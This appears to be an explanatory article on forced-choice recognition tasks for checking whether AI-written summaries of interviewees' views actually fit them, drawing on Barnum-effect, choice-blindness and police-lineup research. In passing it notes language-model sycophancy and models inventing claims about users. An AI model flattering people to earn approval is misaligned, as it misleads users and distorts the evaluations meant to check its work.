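# Forced-choice recognition tasks: testing whether a summary of a person's views fits that person

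## Why not simply ask people whether a summary fits them?

A forced-choice recognition task tests whether a written summary of someone's views fits that person in particular. The participant reads several summaries, one of which is based on their own answers, and has to pick that one out without hints from the researcher. Psychologists have long used these tasks to test personality profiles. They can now also be used to test the summaries AI systems write after interviewing people about their views.

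In a typical case, an AI system spends ten minutes asking a woman how governments should regulate AI. It then writes a paragraph saying that she sees real benefits in the technology, worries about misuse, and wants sensible rules that leave room for innovation. The system asks her, "Is this accurate?", and she clicks yes.

Interviews of this kind already happen on a large scale. Anthropic (2025) used its AI model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, for ten to fifteen minutes each. Nearly 97% felt the conversation had accurately captured their thoughts. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran an experiment on AI safety budgets with 746 people. An AI agent interviewed each participant and then argued on that person's behalf in a group discussion. An agent that has misunderstood its interviewee will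 argue for the wrong thing in that person's name, so it matters how the agent's understanding is checked.

The usual check is endorsement, in which a participant reads a single summary and says, or indicates by a rating, that it is accurate. In *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (2025), for instance, AI models inferred users' perspectives from their chats, and the users were asked to rate how well the models had understood them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) instead used a model to predict from interview transcripts how far each person would support various policies. The predictions matched the stances people had stated at the outset with 82% accuracy. This comparison does not depend on anyone approving a text, but it covers only support and opposition, while a summary also contains reasons, conditions and doubts.

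The problem with the woman's yes is that most of her neighbours would have clicked yes to the same paragraph. It is a generic summary, meaning that its statements are true of most people in the group. Anthis and colleagues met a related problem while building their system with simulated people. They ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents drafted policy statements in ordinary prose, and the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. When the researchers switched to a budget, disagreement appeared. Because these were language models playing people, and they were asked whether they liked a policy, the result is not direct evidence about human endorsement. The change is still instructive because the simulated people could no longer approve more money for one priority without accepting less for another.

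A recognition task does the same for summaries. The researcher shows participants their own summary, made from their answers, interview or chats, next to one or more wrong options, called distractors. The recognition rate is the share of choices in which participants pick their own summary. The chance rate is the share they would be expected to get right if their choices had nothing to do with whose summary is whose. It is 1/m for m equally appealing options, or 25% for four. This method takes more work than asking a yes-or-no question, and the reason for using it comes from what psychologists have learnt since the 1940s about why people say yes.

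### Forer's classroom experiment

A night-club graphologist once offered to read the handwriting of Bertram Forer, a clinical psychologist in Los Angeles, and claimed that the method was proven because clients always confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could do a reading blindfolded and get the same confirmation. His paper *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes how his introductory psychology class bore this out.

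The students filled in the Diagnostic Interest Blank, Forer's questionnaire about hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes. A week later each of the 39 received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life." Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so nobody saw a neighbour's sheet.

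Each student then rated, from 0 to 5, how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics. They also marked each statement in the sketch as true, false or uncertain. Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for a mean of about 4.3. Students rated the questionnaire just as highly, with only one rating below 4. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. When Forer then read the first statement aloud and asked who had found something similar on their sheet, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

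Forer pointed out that every vertebrate has two eyes, so having them doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. Many statements about personality are like this. A client sincerely confirms them because they are true, but anybody else would confirm them just as sincerely. Forer called testing a description by asking its subject "personal validation", and argued that it assumes clients are objective about themselves and know other people well, which is usually not the case. Someone who does not know how common self-doubt is will take a remark about self-doubt as a discovery. Forer wrote that confirmed predictions have to "differentiate among a number of clients" before a psychologist can trust them. A recognition task is one way to test whether they do.

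The students' ratings of the sketch rose with the number of statements they had accepted, but their ratings of the questionnaire did not. The most critical student accepted only 5 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that a minimum of agreement is enough to make people accept the whole instrument. People who rate a company's AI interviewer highly may likewise agree with only a little of its summary of their views.

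No student received a sketch based on their real answers, so the experiment didn't test whether such a sketch would have scored higher. The students were also all from one class, judging their own teacher's test.

### What makes a text easy to accept

Dozens of later studies repeated the demonstration, and psychologists came to call the result the Barnum effect (or Forer effect). It is the tendency to accept a description that fits nearly everyone as an accurate account of oneself. The name refers to P. T. Barnum, the circus owner who aimed to have a little something for everybody. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews this literature and lists four kinds of Barnum statement, with examples from a 1955 paper by Sundberg. All four are easy to adapt to summaries of political or social views, and the last column of the table gives invented examples.

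| Kind | Example about personality | Counterpart about AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "you enjoy a certain amount of change and variety in life" | You want AI to develop responsibly. |
| Double-headed | Generally cheerful and optimistic, but depressed at times | You are hopeful about AI, though some uses worry you. |
| Typical of the person's group | "you find that study is not always easy" (to a student) | You wonder what AI will do to homework (to a teacher). |
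| Favourable | "you are forceful and well-liked by others" | You look at both sides before making up your mind. |

People's accuracy ratings depend on how a text is labelled as well as what it says. In a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, some participants were told that a personality sketch had been written specifically for them, and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated the same kind of general sketch as more accurate. Several later studies replicated this result. Two found no significant difference, though their results mostly leaned the same way. An AI system that has just interviewed someone cannot avoid the "for you" label, because the participant knows where the summary came from.

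People also accept a sketch more readily when it flatters them. Sundberg noticed that the most widely accepted sketches contained five times as many favourable statements as unfavourable ones, against twice as many in the least accepted. Later researchers varied the tone on purpose and mostly confirmed the effect. Dickson and Kelly found one exception, a 1973 study in which judges scored the participants' comments. When two later teams repeated it with direct ratings from the participants, they found the usual preference for favourable sketches. It is hard to say how much of this is vanity because, as some of the researchers in the review pointed out, changing how favourable a statement is also changes how many people it is true of. The statement that somebody likes you, for example, is probably true of most people.

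A simpler alternative to a recognition task is to ask people outright whether the text describes them *as opposed to others*. Some evidence supports this. In 1977, Greene asked students whether a general sketch described them as unique persons, and they said it was accurate but would fit their classmates as well. In a 1984 study, Harris and Greene added feedback based on real test scores, which Forer's design lacked. Participants rated the Barnum text as *more* accurate than the real feedback but less individual. So a researcher who uses accuracy ratings to choose between two ways of writing summaries may choose the one that says less about the person.

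But in other studies in the same review, participants rated "their" sketch once for themselves and once for people in general, and thought it truer of themselves, although everyone had the same sketch. Dickson and Kelly conclude that people can separate accuracy from individuality when asked, but that it is unclear whether they do so unprompted. Even a careful answer to the direct question is still an estimate of what other people are like, and Forer thought clients lacked that knowledge.

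Dickson and Kelly also object to the tone of much of this research, beginning with the word "gullibility" in Forer's subtitle. They argue that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements are true and there is nothing to compare them with. Hardly anyone would agree that they have one brown eye and one grey. This seems right. The woman who approved her bland paragraph was asked whether it was true, and she answered correctly. The problem is the question, because "yes" is the correct answer for nearly everyone. The solution follows from their point about comparison, and it is to give people something to compare the summary with.

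### The habit of saying yes

Survey researchers also distrust agreement because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, which is that people automatically accept a sentence as they understand it and only afterwards reconsider whether it is true. Reconsidering takes effort, so respondents who are tired, bored or in a hurry skip it and agree.

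Acquiescence is easy to confuse with the Barnum effect, since both produce a yes that tells the researcher little. Reversing the statement separates them. Acquiescent respondents will agree that AI needs more regulation and, a page later, that it needs less. Someone under the Barnum effect has read the text and judged it correctly, and would reject its opposite. Forer's students look like the second type, because they did not agree with everything. Of the 39 students, 38 accepted the statement about being critical of oneself, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, while 9 called that statement false and 18 were unsure.

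The two problems also need different fixes. Better writing can fix a generic summary, but it won't stop acquiescent readers from approving a bad one. Acquiescence also varies between groups. Older and less educated people show more of it, according to research reviewed in *Clusters of cultures*, and so do respondents in Spain, Italy and Greece compared with those in Germany, France and England. An AI interviewer could therefore get higher accuracy ratings in Naples than in Hamburg without having understood people there any better. How people are interviewed may matter too, though the evidence in *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* is mixed. Some surveys found more acquiescence by telephone than face to face, while another comparison found no difference.

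### Agreeing with the opposite of one's own answer

Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that the outcome of one's choice has been swapped, suggests that people will also approve a plainly wrong account of their views. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time.

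What holds for faces may not hold for convictions, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles. The others rated statements on current Swedish controversies, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Afterwards the experimenter asked them to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

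By then two of the three statements had changed. The originals were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, revealing the same list with some statements reversed, so that "forbidden" now read "permitted". The participant's rating hadn't moved, so it now meant the opposite. The experimenter summed up the reversed view in a question that began "so you do agree that". An AI interviewer does more or less the same thing when it reads a summary back.

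Participants missed just over half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. This was so even though anyone who claimed afterwards to have felt that something was off counted as having noticed. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgement, 53% of the participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants were more likely to notice when an extreme answer was reversed, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals that turned a 1 into a 9 or a 9 into a 1. Those who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than others.

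The experiment applies only partly to machine-written summaries. Participants believed they were looking at their own pen marks on their own questionnaire, which are stronger evidence of what a person thinks than a paragraph by a machine, so they may have trusted the marks more. Hall and colleagues also did not ask anyone to choose between the original statement and its reversal, so the experiment does not show that a choice would have caught the errors. Nor does it show whether the reversed opinions were ever firm. Perhaps many people could sincerely argue either side of a hard question, which would be a problem for every method that uses the person as the judge, including recognition tasks. The experiment raises a more direct problem for endorsement, since a good share of people will explain and defend a summary that has their position backwards.

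### Flattering predictions from an AI

Most of the Barnum research predates chatbots, but Dickson and Kelly found that people accepted sketches about equally readily whether they seemed to come from a computer or a person. People may accept chatbots' descriptions just as readily. On Chinese social media, people who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortune often report that it is frighteningly accurate. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what supports one's beliefs. That is an interpretation of posts, and people are more likely to post about readings that seem accurate than about ones that don't.

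*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Eunhae Lee's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports an experiment that gives firmer evidence. Pataranutaporn, Lee and colleagues published it in 2026 as *Personal Validation Effect in LLMs* at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The 238 participants, recruited online, gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with 10,000 virtual dollars. They then read three predictions about their future as investors, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality type and one on an AI's analysis of their play.

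All the predictions were written in advance and had nothing to do with the participant. Half the participants (119), chosen at random, read three predictions that each said they were rational investors who could expect above-average returns. The other half read three saying they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Everyone rated each prediction on a seven-point scale for validity, personalisation, reliability and usefulness.

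Participants rated the favourable predictions higher on every measure. The average rating for validity was 4.89, against 3.70 for the unfavourable predictions, and for personalisation it was 5.18 against 3.70. After adjusting for participants' traits, Lee put the advantage for predictions labelled as AI at 36% for validity, 42% for personalisation, 27% for reliability and 22% for usefulness. Percentages are a slightly odd way to express ratings on a scale that starts at 1. In points, the adjusted gap in validity was 1.37 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants found astrology less credible than AI overall, but the effect of a favourable prediction did not differ measurably between the three supposed sources. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a companion analysis of the same people, found that those who believed the astrological and personality-based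 predictions also tended to believe the AI predictions.

The personalisation result is the most troubling one for testing summaries, because participants were answering something close to the direct question about individuality, and flattery affected that answer more than any other. Still, the experiment doesn't show exactly what flattery did. The two versions differed in content as well as tone, and if most people consider themselves sensible with money, more of them had grounds to believe the favourable version. There was no neutral version, so praise may have raised the ratings or criticism may have lowered them. The predictions also concerned future behaviour, which participants couldn't check at the time, whereas people have at least some access to their own opinions. But language models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree too readily. Summaries that include a few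 compliments will probably get higher accuracy ratings even if they describe people no more accurately.

### What a forced choice changes

The effect of acquiescence on the two methods can be worked out. Suppose that a share *a* of the participants say yes to whatever they read, and that the rest approve their own summary with probability *q*. The share of endorsements is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

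If 40% say yes out of habit and the others approve half the time, the researcher records 70% approval, 20 points more than the summaries have earned. Now give the same people *m* summaries in random order and ask which one is theirs. "Yes" is no longer an available answer. Participants who do not weigh the content can only pick blindly, and they hit their own summary with probability 1/*m*. If the others recognise theirs with probability *r*, the recognition rate is

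*a*/*m* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

With four options and *r* at one half, that comes to 40%, 10 points below the attentive participants' rate. Inattention still distorts the result, but it pulls the figure towards the chance rate and cannot raise it above that rate.

Generic summaries lose their advantage in the same way. If Forer had given each student four sketches, their own and those of three classmates, and asked them to find their own, all four would have had the same text. About 10 of the 39 students would have picked the right one by luck, even though the students rated the sketch 4.3 out of 5 on average.

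Flattery is harder to get rid of. If the woman's own summary calls her thoughtful and the other three are plainly worded, she may choose it for the compliment. She may also recognise it by something that has little to do with her views, such as a mention of her job or a phrase she remembers using. Since she is only looking for the best fit among four, she can pick her own summary even though it gets one of her main points wrong, and the people in the park suggest that she might not notice the error. A wrong choice doesn't necessarily mean that her summary is inaccurate, either. If three people want the same rules on AI for the same reasons, none of them will be able to tell their summaries apart, however faithful each one is.

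## How is a recognition task built, and where do the wrong summaries come from?

Police have used recognition tasks with faces for more than 150 years. A witness looks at a row of people, one of whom is the suspect, and says which one committed the crime. The others are fillers, people the police know to be innocent. In *Lineup Construction and Lineup Fairness*, Malpass, Tredoux and McQuiston-Surrett trace the practice to a mid-19th-century order by a Middlesex magistrate, who wanted something fairer than having witnesses point at the accused in court.

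A police lineup works only if its fillers are plausible choices. In a South African robbery case, the witness had reported three Indian robbers, and the police stood three Indian suspects next to three white fillers. The court dismissed the identification because the suspects were the only three people the witness could have picked. A recognition task fails in the same way if, for instance, only one of the summaries mentions the participant's job. Researchers can borrow what psychologists have learnt about fair lineups, and because they, unlike the police, know the right answer, they can see directly how often participants choose it.

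### Collecting the material and writing the summaries

The researcher first collects answers, an interview or chats from every participant. It helps to ask everyone the same main questions, because summaries of conversations about different subjects are easy to tell apart by subject alone. A short, separate questionnaire on the same issue is also useful for later identifying participants with similar views.

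One AI model or one trained writer then summarises all the material, following the same instructions and word limit. If a model summarised participants' own views and a person wrote the distractors, participants could choose by writing style instead of content. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), Australians compared two summaries of one medical consultation, one by the AI model GPT-4 and one by a clinician. How empathetic they found each summary depended heavily on its voice, tone and framing. They were much less consistent about which summary the AI wrote, so style can sway people even when they can't reliably tell who wrote the text.

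The researcher should also compare each summary with its source, because AI models sometimes invent things about people. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a way to do this on a large scale. An AI judge receives the known facts about a user and a text written for that user, lists every claim the text makes about the user, and classifies each by whether the facts support it. If the recognition task is meant to test the AI's summaries, the researcher should record the errors but leave them in, because correcting them would mean testing the researcher's editing.

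Suppose that the woman who approved the bland paragraph about AI is a radiographer, and that a better interviewer now asks her whether companies should have to test powerful AI models before releasing them. The first draft of her summary reads:

> As a radiographer, you have seen outside inspectors catch faults in hospital scanners, so you want outside examiners to test powerful AI models before release. You think the state should pay the examiners, because companies shouldn't "mark their own homework". You also think small companies should face the same test as large ones, even if that delays useful medical tools.

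This summary is far more informative than the old one, but it wouldn't work in a recognition task. She could pick it out from any number of others within seconds, without considering whether it is right about AI.

### Removing the giveaways

Facts about the person's life are the most obvious giveaway. Police guidance in the United States, which Malpass and colleagues quote, says that if the witness described a scar or tattoo, the police should either hide it on the suspect or add it to the fillers. A researcher can likewise delete the person's job from her summary or write the same job into every option.

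Her belief in outside tests comes from the scanner inspections, so deleting her job from the summary keeps her conclusion but removes part of how she reached it. If she then fails to recognise the summary, the cause may be the editing rather than the AI. Writing "radiographer" into all the options keeps the fact but attaches it to other people's opinions, where it may look out of place. A compromise is to state her reason in general terms, such as "outside inspectors catch faults that makers miss". A researcher with enough participants can also run the task with and without the life facts to measure how much they help.

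Topics can give a summary away just as easily. If a participant was the only person to bring up medical tools, she will look for the summary that mentions them. The problem is worst with free conversation. The 20 participants in *AI and My Values* (2026) chatted with an AI companion for about a month and covered 110 topics each on average. One of them said that if you keep telling it about your job, it will know you only by your job. The remedy is to leave out anything outside the common questions, or to take distractors from people who raised the same topics. But the topics people raise unprompted may be among the most individual things about them, and a task restricted to the common questions cannot measure whether the AI noticed those topics.

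She will also remember some of her own phrases, such as "mark their own homework." The writer can paraphrase them, and software can search for runs of words that appear in both the transcript and the summary. Waiting a week or two before the task makes remembered wording less useful, although some people will change their minds in the meantime. Paraphrasing removes a clue, but it also loses a little meaning. A flat sentence about conflicts of interest would lose the slight mockery of the companies in her phrase. The interviewers for *AI and My Values* deliberately asked participants about statements they fully believed but would never put that way. A task without her phrases tests whether the summary matches her beliefs, but not whether it sounds like her. If an AI is going to speak on her behalf in a discussion, her voice may deserve a separate test.

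Style and length may affect recognition even when all the texts draw on the same kind of source. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 people at the streaming company Deezer to rate 17 descriptions of musical taste. Twelve were based on the participant's own listening history and five on those of random other users. Three AI models wrote the descriptions, under instructions not to rely too heavily on artist and track names, which would have given away whose history it was. Llama wrote the longest descriptions, averaging 638 characters against Gemini's 396, and received the highest ratings. Sguerra and colleagues suspect that form influenced whether people recognised themselves. Length and model varied together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

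A fixed word limit solves the problem of length, but it cuts detail from summaries of complicated views. It also leads to padding in summaries of people who said little, and a model is most likely to invent views when it pads. The safest way to control for style is to have the model first reduce each interview to a plain list of positions and reasons, then write each summary from its list. This also removes most of the phrases that people would remember using.

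Compliments are easier to deal with, because the researcher can cut "you have thought carefully" without losing anything about her view of AI. But some positions are themselves flattering. For example, a person who would wait longer for medicine in the interest of safety sounds public-spirited. The researcher can ask outsiders to rate how favourable each summary sounds, then choose distractors with similar ratings.

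### Five kinds of distractor

The table shows the radiographer's summary after editing, with one distractor of each kind. All six texts are between 47 and 50 words long.

| Source | Text | What it suggests if she chooses it over her own |
|---|---|---|
| Her own interview | Outside examiners should test powerful AI models for dangers before release. The state should pay them, because examiners on a company's payroll would go easy on it. Small companies should face the same test as large ones. A delay to useful medical tools is a price worth paying. | (This is the correct choice.) |
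| A random other participant | Governments should worry less about dangerous AI models and more about jobs. Companies that replace staff with AI should pay for retraining, because workers cannot afford it themselves. Schools should keep AI out of lessons until children can write well. Artists should be able to refuse training on their work. | Her summary is badly wrong, or she didn't read the options properly. |
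| The participant with the most similar views | Outside examiners should test powerful AI models for dangers before release. Companies should pay them, because taxpayers should not bear the cost of a private product. No company should be too small for the test. If new medical tools come later as a result, patients can wait. | Her summary has her on the right side but may be wrong about who should pay, or she doesn't much care who pays. |
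| The opposite of her own summary | Companies should be free to release powerful AI models without outside tests. The state should stay out of it, because its examiners would be slow and easily fooled. If there must be tests, small companies should be exempt. Delaying useful medical tools is too high a price for safety. | Her summary may have her main position backwards. |
| A model with no data on her | AI will bring real benefits, especially in medicine, but people could also misuse it. Governments should set sensible rules, because companies cannot decide everything for themselves. The rules should be fair to companies of every size. They should protect the public and still leave room for innovation. | The details in her summary are wrong, or she prefers a text she can't fault. |
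| Her own summary with one commitment changed | Outside examiners should test powerful AI models for dangers before release. The state should pay them, because examiners on a company's payroll would go easy on it. Small companies should face a lighter test than large ones. A delay to useful medical tools is a price worth paying. | Her summary is wrong about small companies, or she has no settled view on them. |

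Using a random participant's summary as the wrong option tests whether her own summary distinguishes her from an arbitrary member of the group. This is harder when the group's members mostly agree. A random person in a national sample will often disagree with her about the main question, but nearly everyone at a conference of safety inspectors may want outside tests. The random text in the table is also too easy to rule out, because it deals with jobs, schools and artists, which she never talked about.

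The summary of a participant's near neighbour, the person with the most similar views, tests whether her own summary gets the details right. The researcher can find this person with the separate questionnaire, for example by adding up how far apart two people's answers are on each item and picking the person with the smallest total. Searching for the most similar *summary* instead would be a mistake, because if the AI writes much the same about everybody, that summary may belong to someone who disagrees with her. The nearest of 5,000 people will usually be much closer to her than the nearest of 50, so summaries of the same quality will usually produce a lower recognition rate in the larger study.

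Comparison with a generic summary shows whether the interview added anything. To write the generic summary, the model gets the policy question and the usual instructions but no transcript. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) made a similar comparison, but with responses to everyday scenarios instead of summaries of views. Its 20 participants ranked a response based on a profile that an AI had inferred from their messages, one based on their own questionnaire answers, and a generic one. The radiographer may choose the generic summary over her own because it contains almost nothing she could object to, while her own takes four definite positions and could be wrong about any of them.

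Changing one commitment lets the researcher test a single point. The changed text has to remain coherent, so any reason that depended on the old commitment must change too. A forced choice is useful here because of choice blindness. Like the people in the Swedish park, the 56 participants who answered political questions for *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* saw only the altered version of their answers, and they noticed just 40% of the 131 changes. A participant in a recognition task can compare both versions, so a preference for the wrong one is less likely to come from careless reading. The researcher can then check the transcript. If the participant clearly said that small companies should face the same test, the AI understood her, and her opinion was not firm or has changed since.

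### Why beating an opposite proves so little

A little arithmetic shows the difference between an opposite and a near neighbour. Suppose that a summary makes several equally important claims and is right about a share *p* of them. Its exact opposite reverses every claim, so it is right about 1 − *p*. A participant who picks the better fit will choose her own summary whenever

*p* > 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* > ½.

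If a neighbour's summary replaces the opposite, and a share *s* of its claims happens to be true of her, her own summary wins only if *p* > *s*.

If the AI had misunderstood the radiographer and written that small companies should face a lighter test, her summary would be right on three of its four commitments. Its opposite would be right on only one, so she would easily choose her own. But the neighbour in the table also agrees with her on three of the four, differing only on who pays, so she would have no reason to prefer either text and would have to guess. Summaries could therefore get almost half of people's views wrong and still be recognised 100% of the time against their opposites. Real participants will give some points more weight than others, but that can make the problem worse. If the question of whether to test at all matters more to them than the other points combined, a summary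 that is right only on that question will still beat its opposite.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found a similar pattern with characters played by an AI model. A description giving only age, gender and occupation was enough to tell apart two characters with very different personalities. Further detail added almost nothing for those pairs, but it was decisive when the characters were alike. The researchers measured how well the simulated personalities could be matched to the right characters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Fuller descriptions raised the score from 0.73 to 0.98, and most of the gain came from pairs that were hard to tell apart. The characters were not real people, but the reason for the result applies to people too.

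Opposites are still popular because a model can write one in seconds and the researcher needs no other participants. *AI and My Values* paired charts of people's values with reversed charts, and *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024) had learners choose between their true profile and its opposite. Opposites are most useful for catching serious errors, since a participant who prefers the opposite of her summary has probably found one. When the alternative is a summary of someone with similar views, a correct choice is more informative than a wrong one, which may only mean that the two people agree.

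### How similar should a distractor be?

A distractor can be too similar to the right answer. Lineup researchers debated this problem decades ago. Traditionally, they chose fillers who looked like the suspect, but Luus and Wells (1991), in *Eyewitness identification and the selection of distracters for lineups*, pointed out that this method has no natural stopping point. Taken to its conclusion, it produces a lineup of the suspect's clones, which no witness could get right however good their memory. They proposed choosing fillers who fit the witness's *description* of the culprit. If the witness remembers a tall man with a beard, every filler should be tall and bearded, but their noses can differ as much as noses normally do. A witness who remembers the culprit's face can then use the nose to identify him, while one who remembers only the description has to guess.

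The distractors in a recognition task should all share whatever the researcher thinks should not be enough for a correct choice. For example, if an AI can easily learn that the radiographer wants outside tests, every distractor should describe someone who wants outside tests. These people's views on payment, small firms and delays can differ naturally, so any success has to come from those details.

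Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, apply much the same rule to AI systems that tailor their answers to a user's history. A record from that history may help the system because it reveals something about the user, or only because it is a useful example. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues replace the record with one from another user, matched on task, subject, length and relevance to the current request, but not on how the user responded. For summaries of views, this means drawing distractors from people who answered the same questions at similar length, whatever their answers were. This is a good replacement for choosing a participant purely at random, because it prevents the topic mismatch in the table.

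Malpass and colleagues report an advantage for lineup fillers who match the witness's description, but *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* cites experiments that failed to find one. It also warns that witnesses often leave out important features, and that choosing fillers from a description with few details can put an innocent suspect at risk of being misidentified. A researcher who matches distractors only on "supports regulation" runs a similar risk, because the person's own summary may still be the only one about testing.

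Choosing by likeness has another drawback, which affects distractors made by altering the person's own summary. Malpass and colleagues describe studies in which fillers picked for their resemblance to the suspect made the suspect stand out, because all the other faces had something in common with the suspect's. Similarly, if the radiographer's summary is shown with its opposite and the copy with one change, a stranger could work out which is the original, because the other two are variations on it. To avoid this, the researcher can show each altered text in a separate pair with the person's own summary, or add an altered copy of the neighbour's summary so that the options contain two originals.

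### Checking the options with mock witnesses

Researchers are poor judges of their own distractors, since they know which text is the real one. Lineup research has a check for this, which began with a Canadian criminal case. A witness had picked a man out of a lineup of twelve, although she could describe the culprit only as attractive. The psychologists Doob and Kirshenbaum (1973), whose work Malpass and colleagues recount, had 20 people rate the looks of everyone in the lineup, and the suspect scored well above the fillers. They then gave a photograph of the lineup and the witness's description to about two dozen people who had seen nothing of the crime. More than half of these "mock witnesses" picked the suspect, compared with the roughly one in twelve expected in a fair lineup.

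For a recognition task, the mock witnesses are people who have never met the participant or read the interview, and they guess which option is real. Malpass and colleagues recommend repeating the check with different amounts of information, which works well for summaries. If strangers who know nothing about the radiographer choose her summary far more often than the others, something in the writing makes it stand out. If they can identify it only once they know that she works in a hospital, the summary still includes a revealing fact about her life (perhaps the medical tools). If they can identify it when they know that she supports outside tests, the distractors don't match her view on the main question.

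The guesses also show how many of the options are serious candidates. Malpass and colleagues give a formula by Tredoux for this number, called the effective size. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of mock witnesses choosing each of *k* options, the effective size is

*E′* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²).

With four equally popular options, each share is ¼ and *E′* is 4. If 24 mock witnesses split 12, 6, 6 and 0, the squared shares add up to 0.375 and *E′* is about 2.7. The task then effectively has fewer than three options, so a recognition rate above 25% may have nothing to do with recognition.

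Adding options helps less than one might expect. In the experiment behind the *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, lineups of 6, 9 and 12 people had average effective sizes of only 4.0, 5.3 and 6.6. Reading a summary also takes longer than looking at a face. Twelve 50-word summaries fill a page and a half, and few participants will read the last as carefully as the first. It is probably better to use four or five well-chosen options than twelve chosen carelessly.

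If an option fails the check, the researcher replaces it and tests again. Dutch police do this with faces, according to *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure*. Mock witnesses get a general description and point out anyone who stands out for any reason. In that study, the researchers dropped or replaced several fillers after the first round, then ran a second. *The Jena Eyewitness Research Stimuli (JERS)* reports lineups that passed. In lineups of nine, where chance is 11%, mock witnesses chose the two culprits 6.9% and 13.1% of the time, both close enough to chance for samples of that size.

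Passing the mock-witness check does not guarantee fairness. Mock witnesses work from clues in the lineup, while real witnesses rely on memory, so they may notice different things. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* found that traces of digital editing in the photographs influenced mock witnesses, and cautions that results from real eyewitnesses may differ. It still describes the check as the best one available before a lineup is used. The effect of editing matters for summaries because some distractors are edited texts. An opposite made by reversing every sentence can sound stilted, and strangers will notice. Each set of options in a recognition task is different, so checking them all takes a lot of work, but a random sample will reveal most of the recurring faults.

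### Running the task

The computer should put the options in a new random order for each participant, because position can influence people without their knowledge. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection* reports, as its title indicates, that position influenced witnesses' guesses but not their ability to detect the culprit's presence. Random order spreads guesses based on position evenly over the options.

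Nobody who talks to the participant should know which summary is correct. Psychologists have recommended this for police lineups since the late 1980s, according to Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, because officers can steer a witness without meaning to. A web page can also reveal the answer, for example if the correct summary appears a few seconds after the others because the model is still writing it. Preparing all the summaries beforehand prevents this.

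The wording of the question decides what the task measures. "Which was written about you?" has one correct answer, and the person may use any clue to find it. The radiographer may even recognise her summary by a mistake in it, if she remembers the interviewer misunderstanding her about small companies. If she is asked "Which describes you best?", she has to judge the content, and a mistake rightly counts against a summary. But choosing the neighbour's summary is then not necessarily an error, because it may really describe her better. Flattery also has more influence on the answer to this question, since people may choose the description they would like to deserve.

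"Which describes you best?" is the better main question for testing whether a summary fits. The researcher can ask "Which was written about you?" afterwards and look more closely at people who answer the two differently. The main question should come first because people who have just tried to identify their own summary will find it hard to forget which one they chose. Its instructions should not stress that one of the texts is about the participant, because participants can then simply look for the text most likely to be theirs. Malpass and colleagues note that witnesses can do the same with a lineup when they assume the culprit must be in it.

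Many lineups let the witness say that the culprit isn't there. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, for example, included a red X beside the six faces for this answer. A forced choice doesn't allow it, so some participants will pick the least bad of several poor descriptions. To find out how many do, the researcher asks participants to rate every option on the same scale after choosing. A participant who chooses her own summary but rates it 3 out of 7 has recognised it even though it describes her poorly. If she rates both her own and the neighbour's 6, she was close to guessing. Participants should learn which summary was theirs only after rating all of them. *AI and My Values* followed this order when it had participants rate how much unlabelled AI responses sounded like them.

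The last step is to ask the person to explain their choice in a sentence or two. "It's the one about the state paying" points to a commitment, while "it sounded like me" points to style. "I remember saying that" shows that the editing left in a detail that gave the summary away. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* collected optional short reasons like these along with rankings and ratings.

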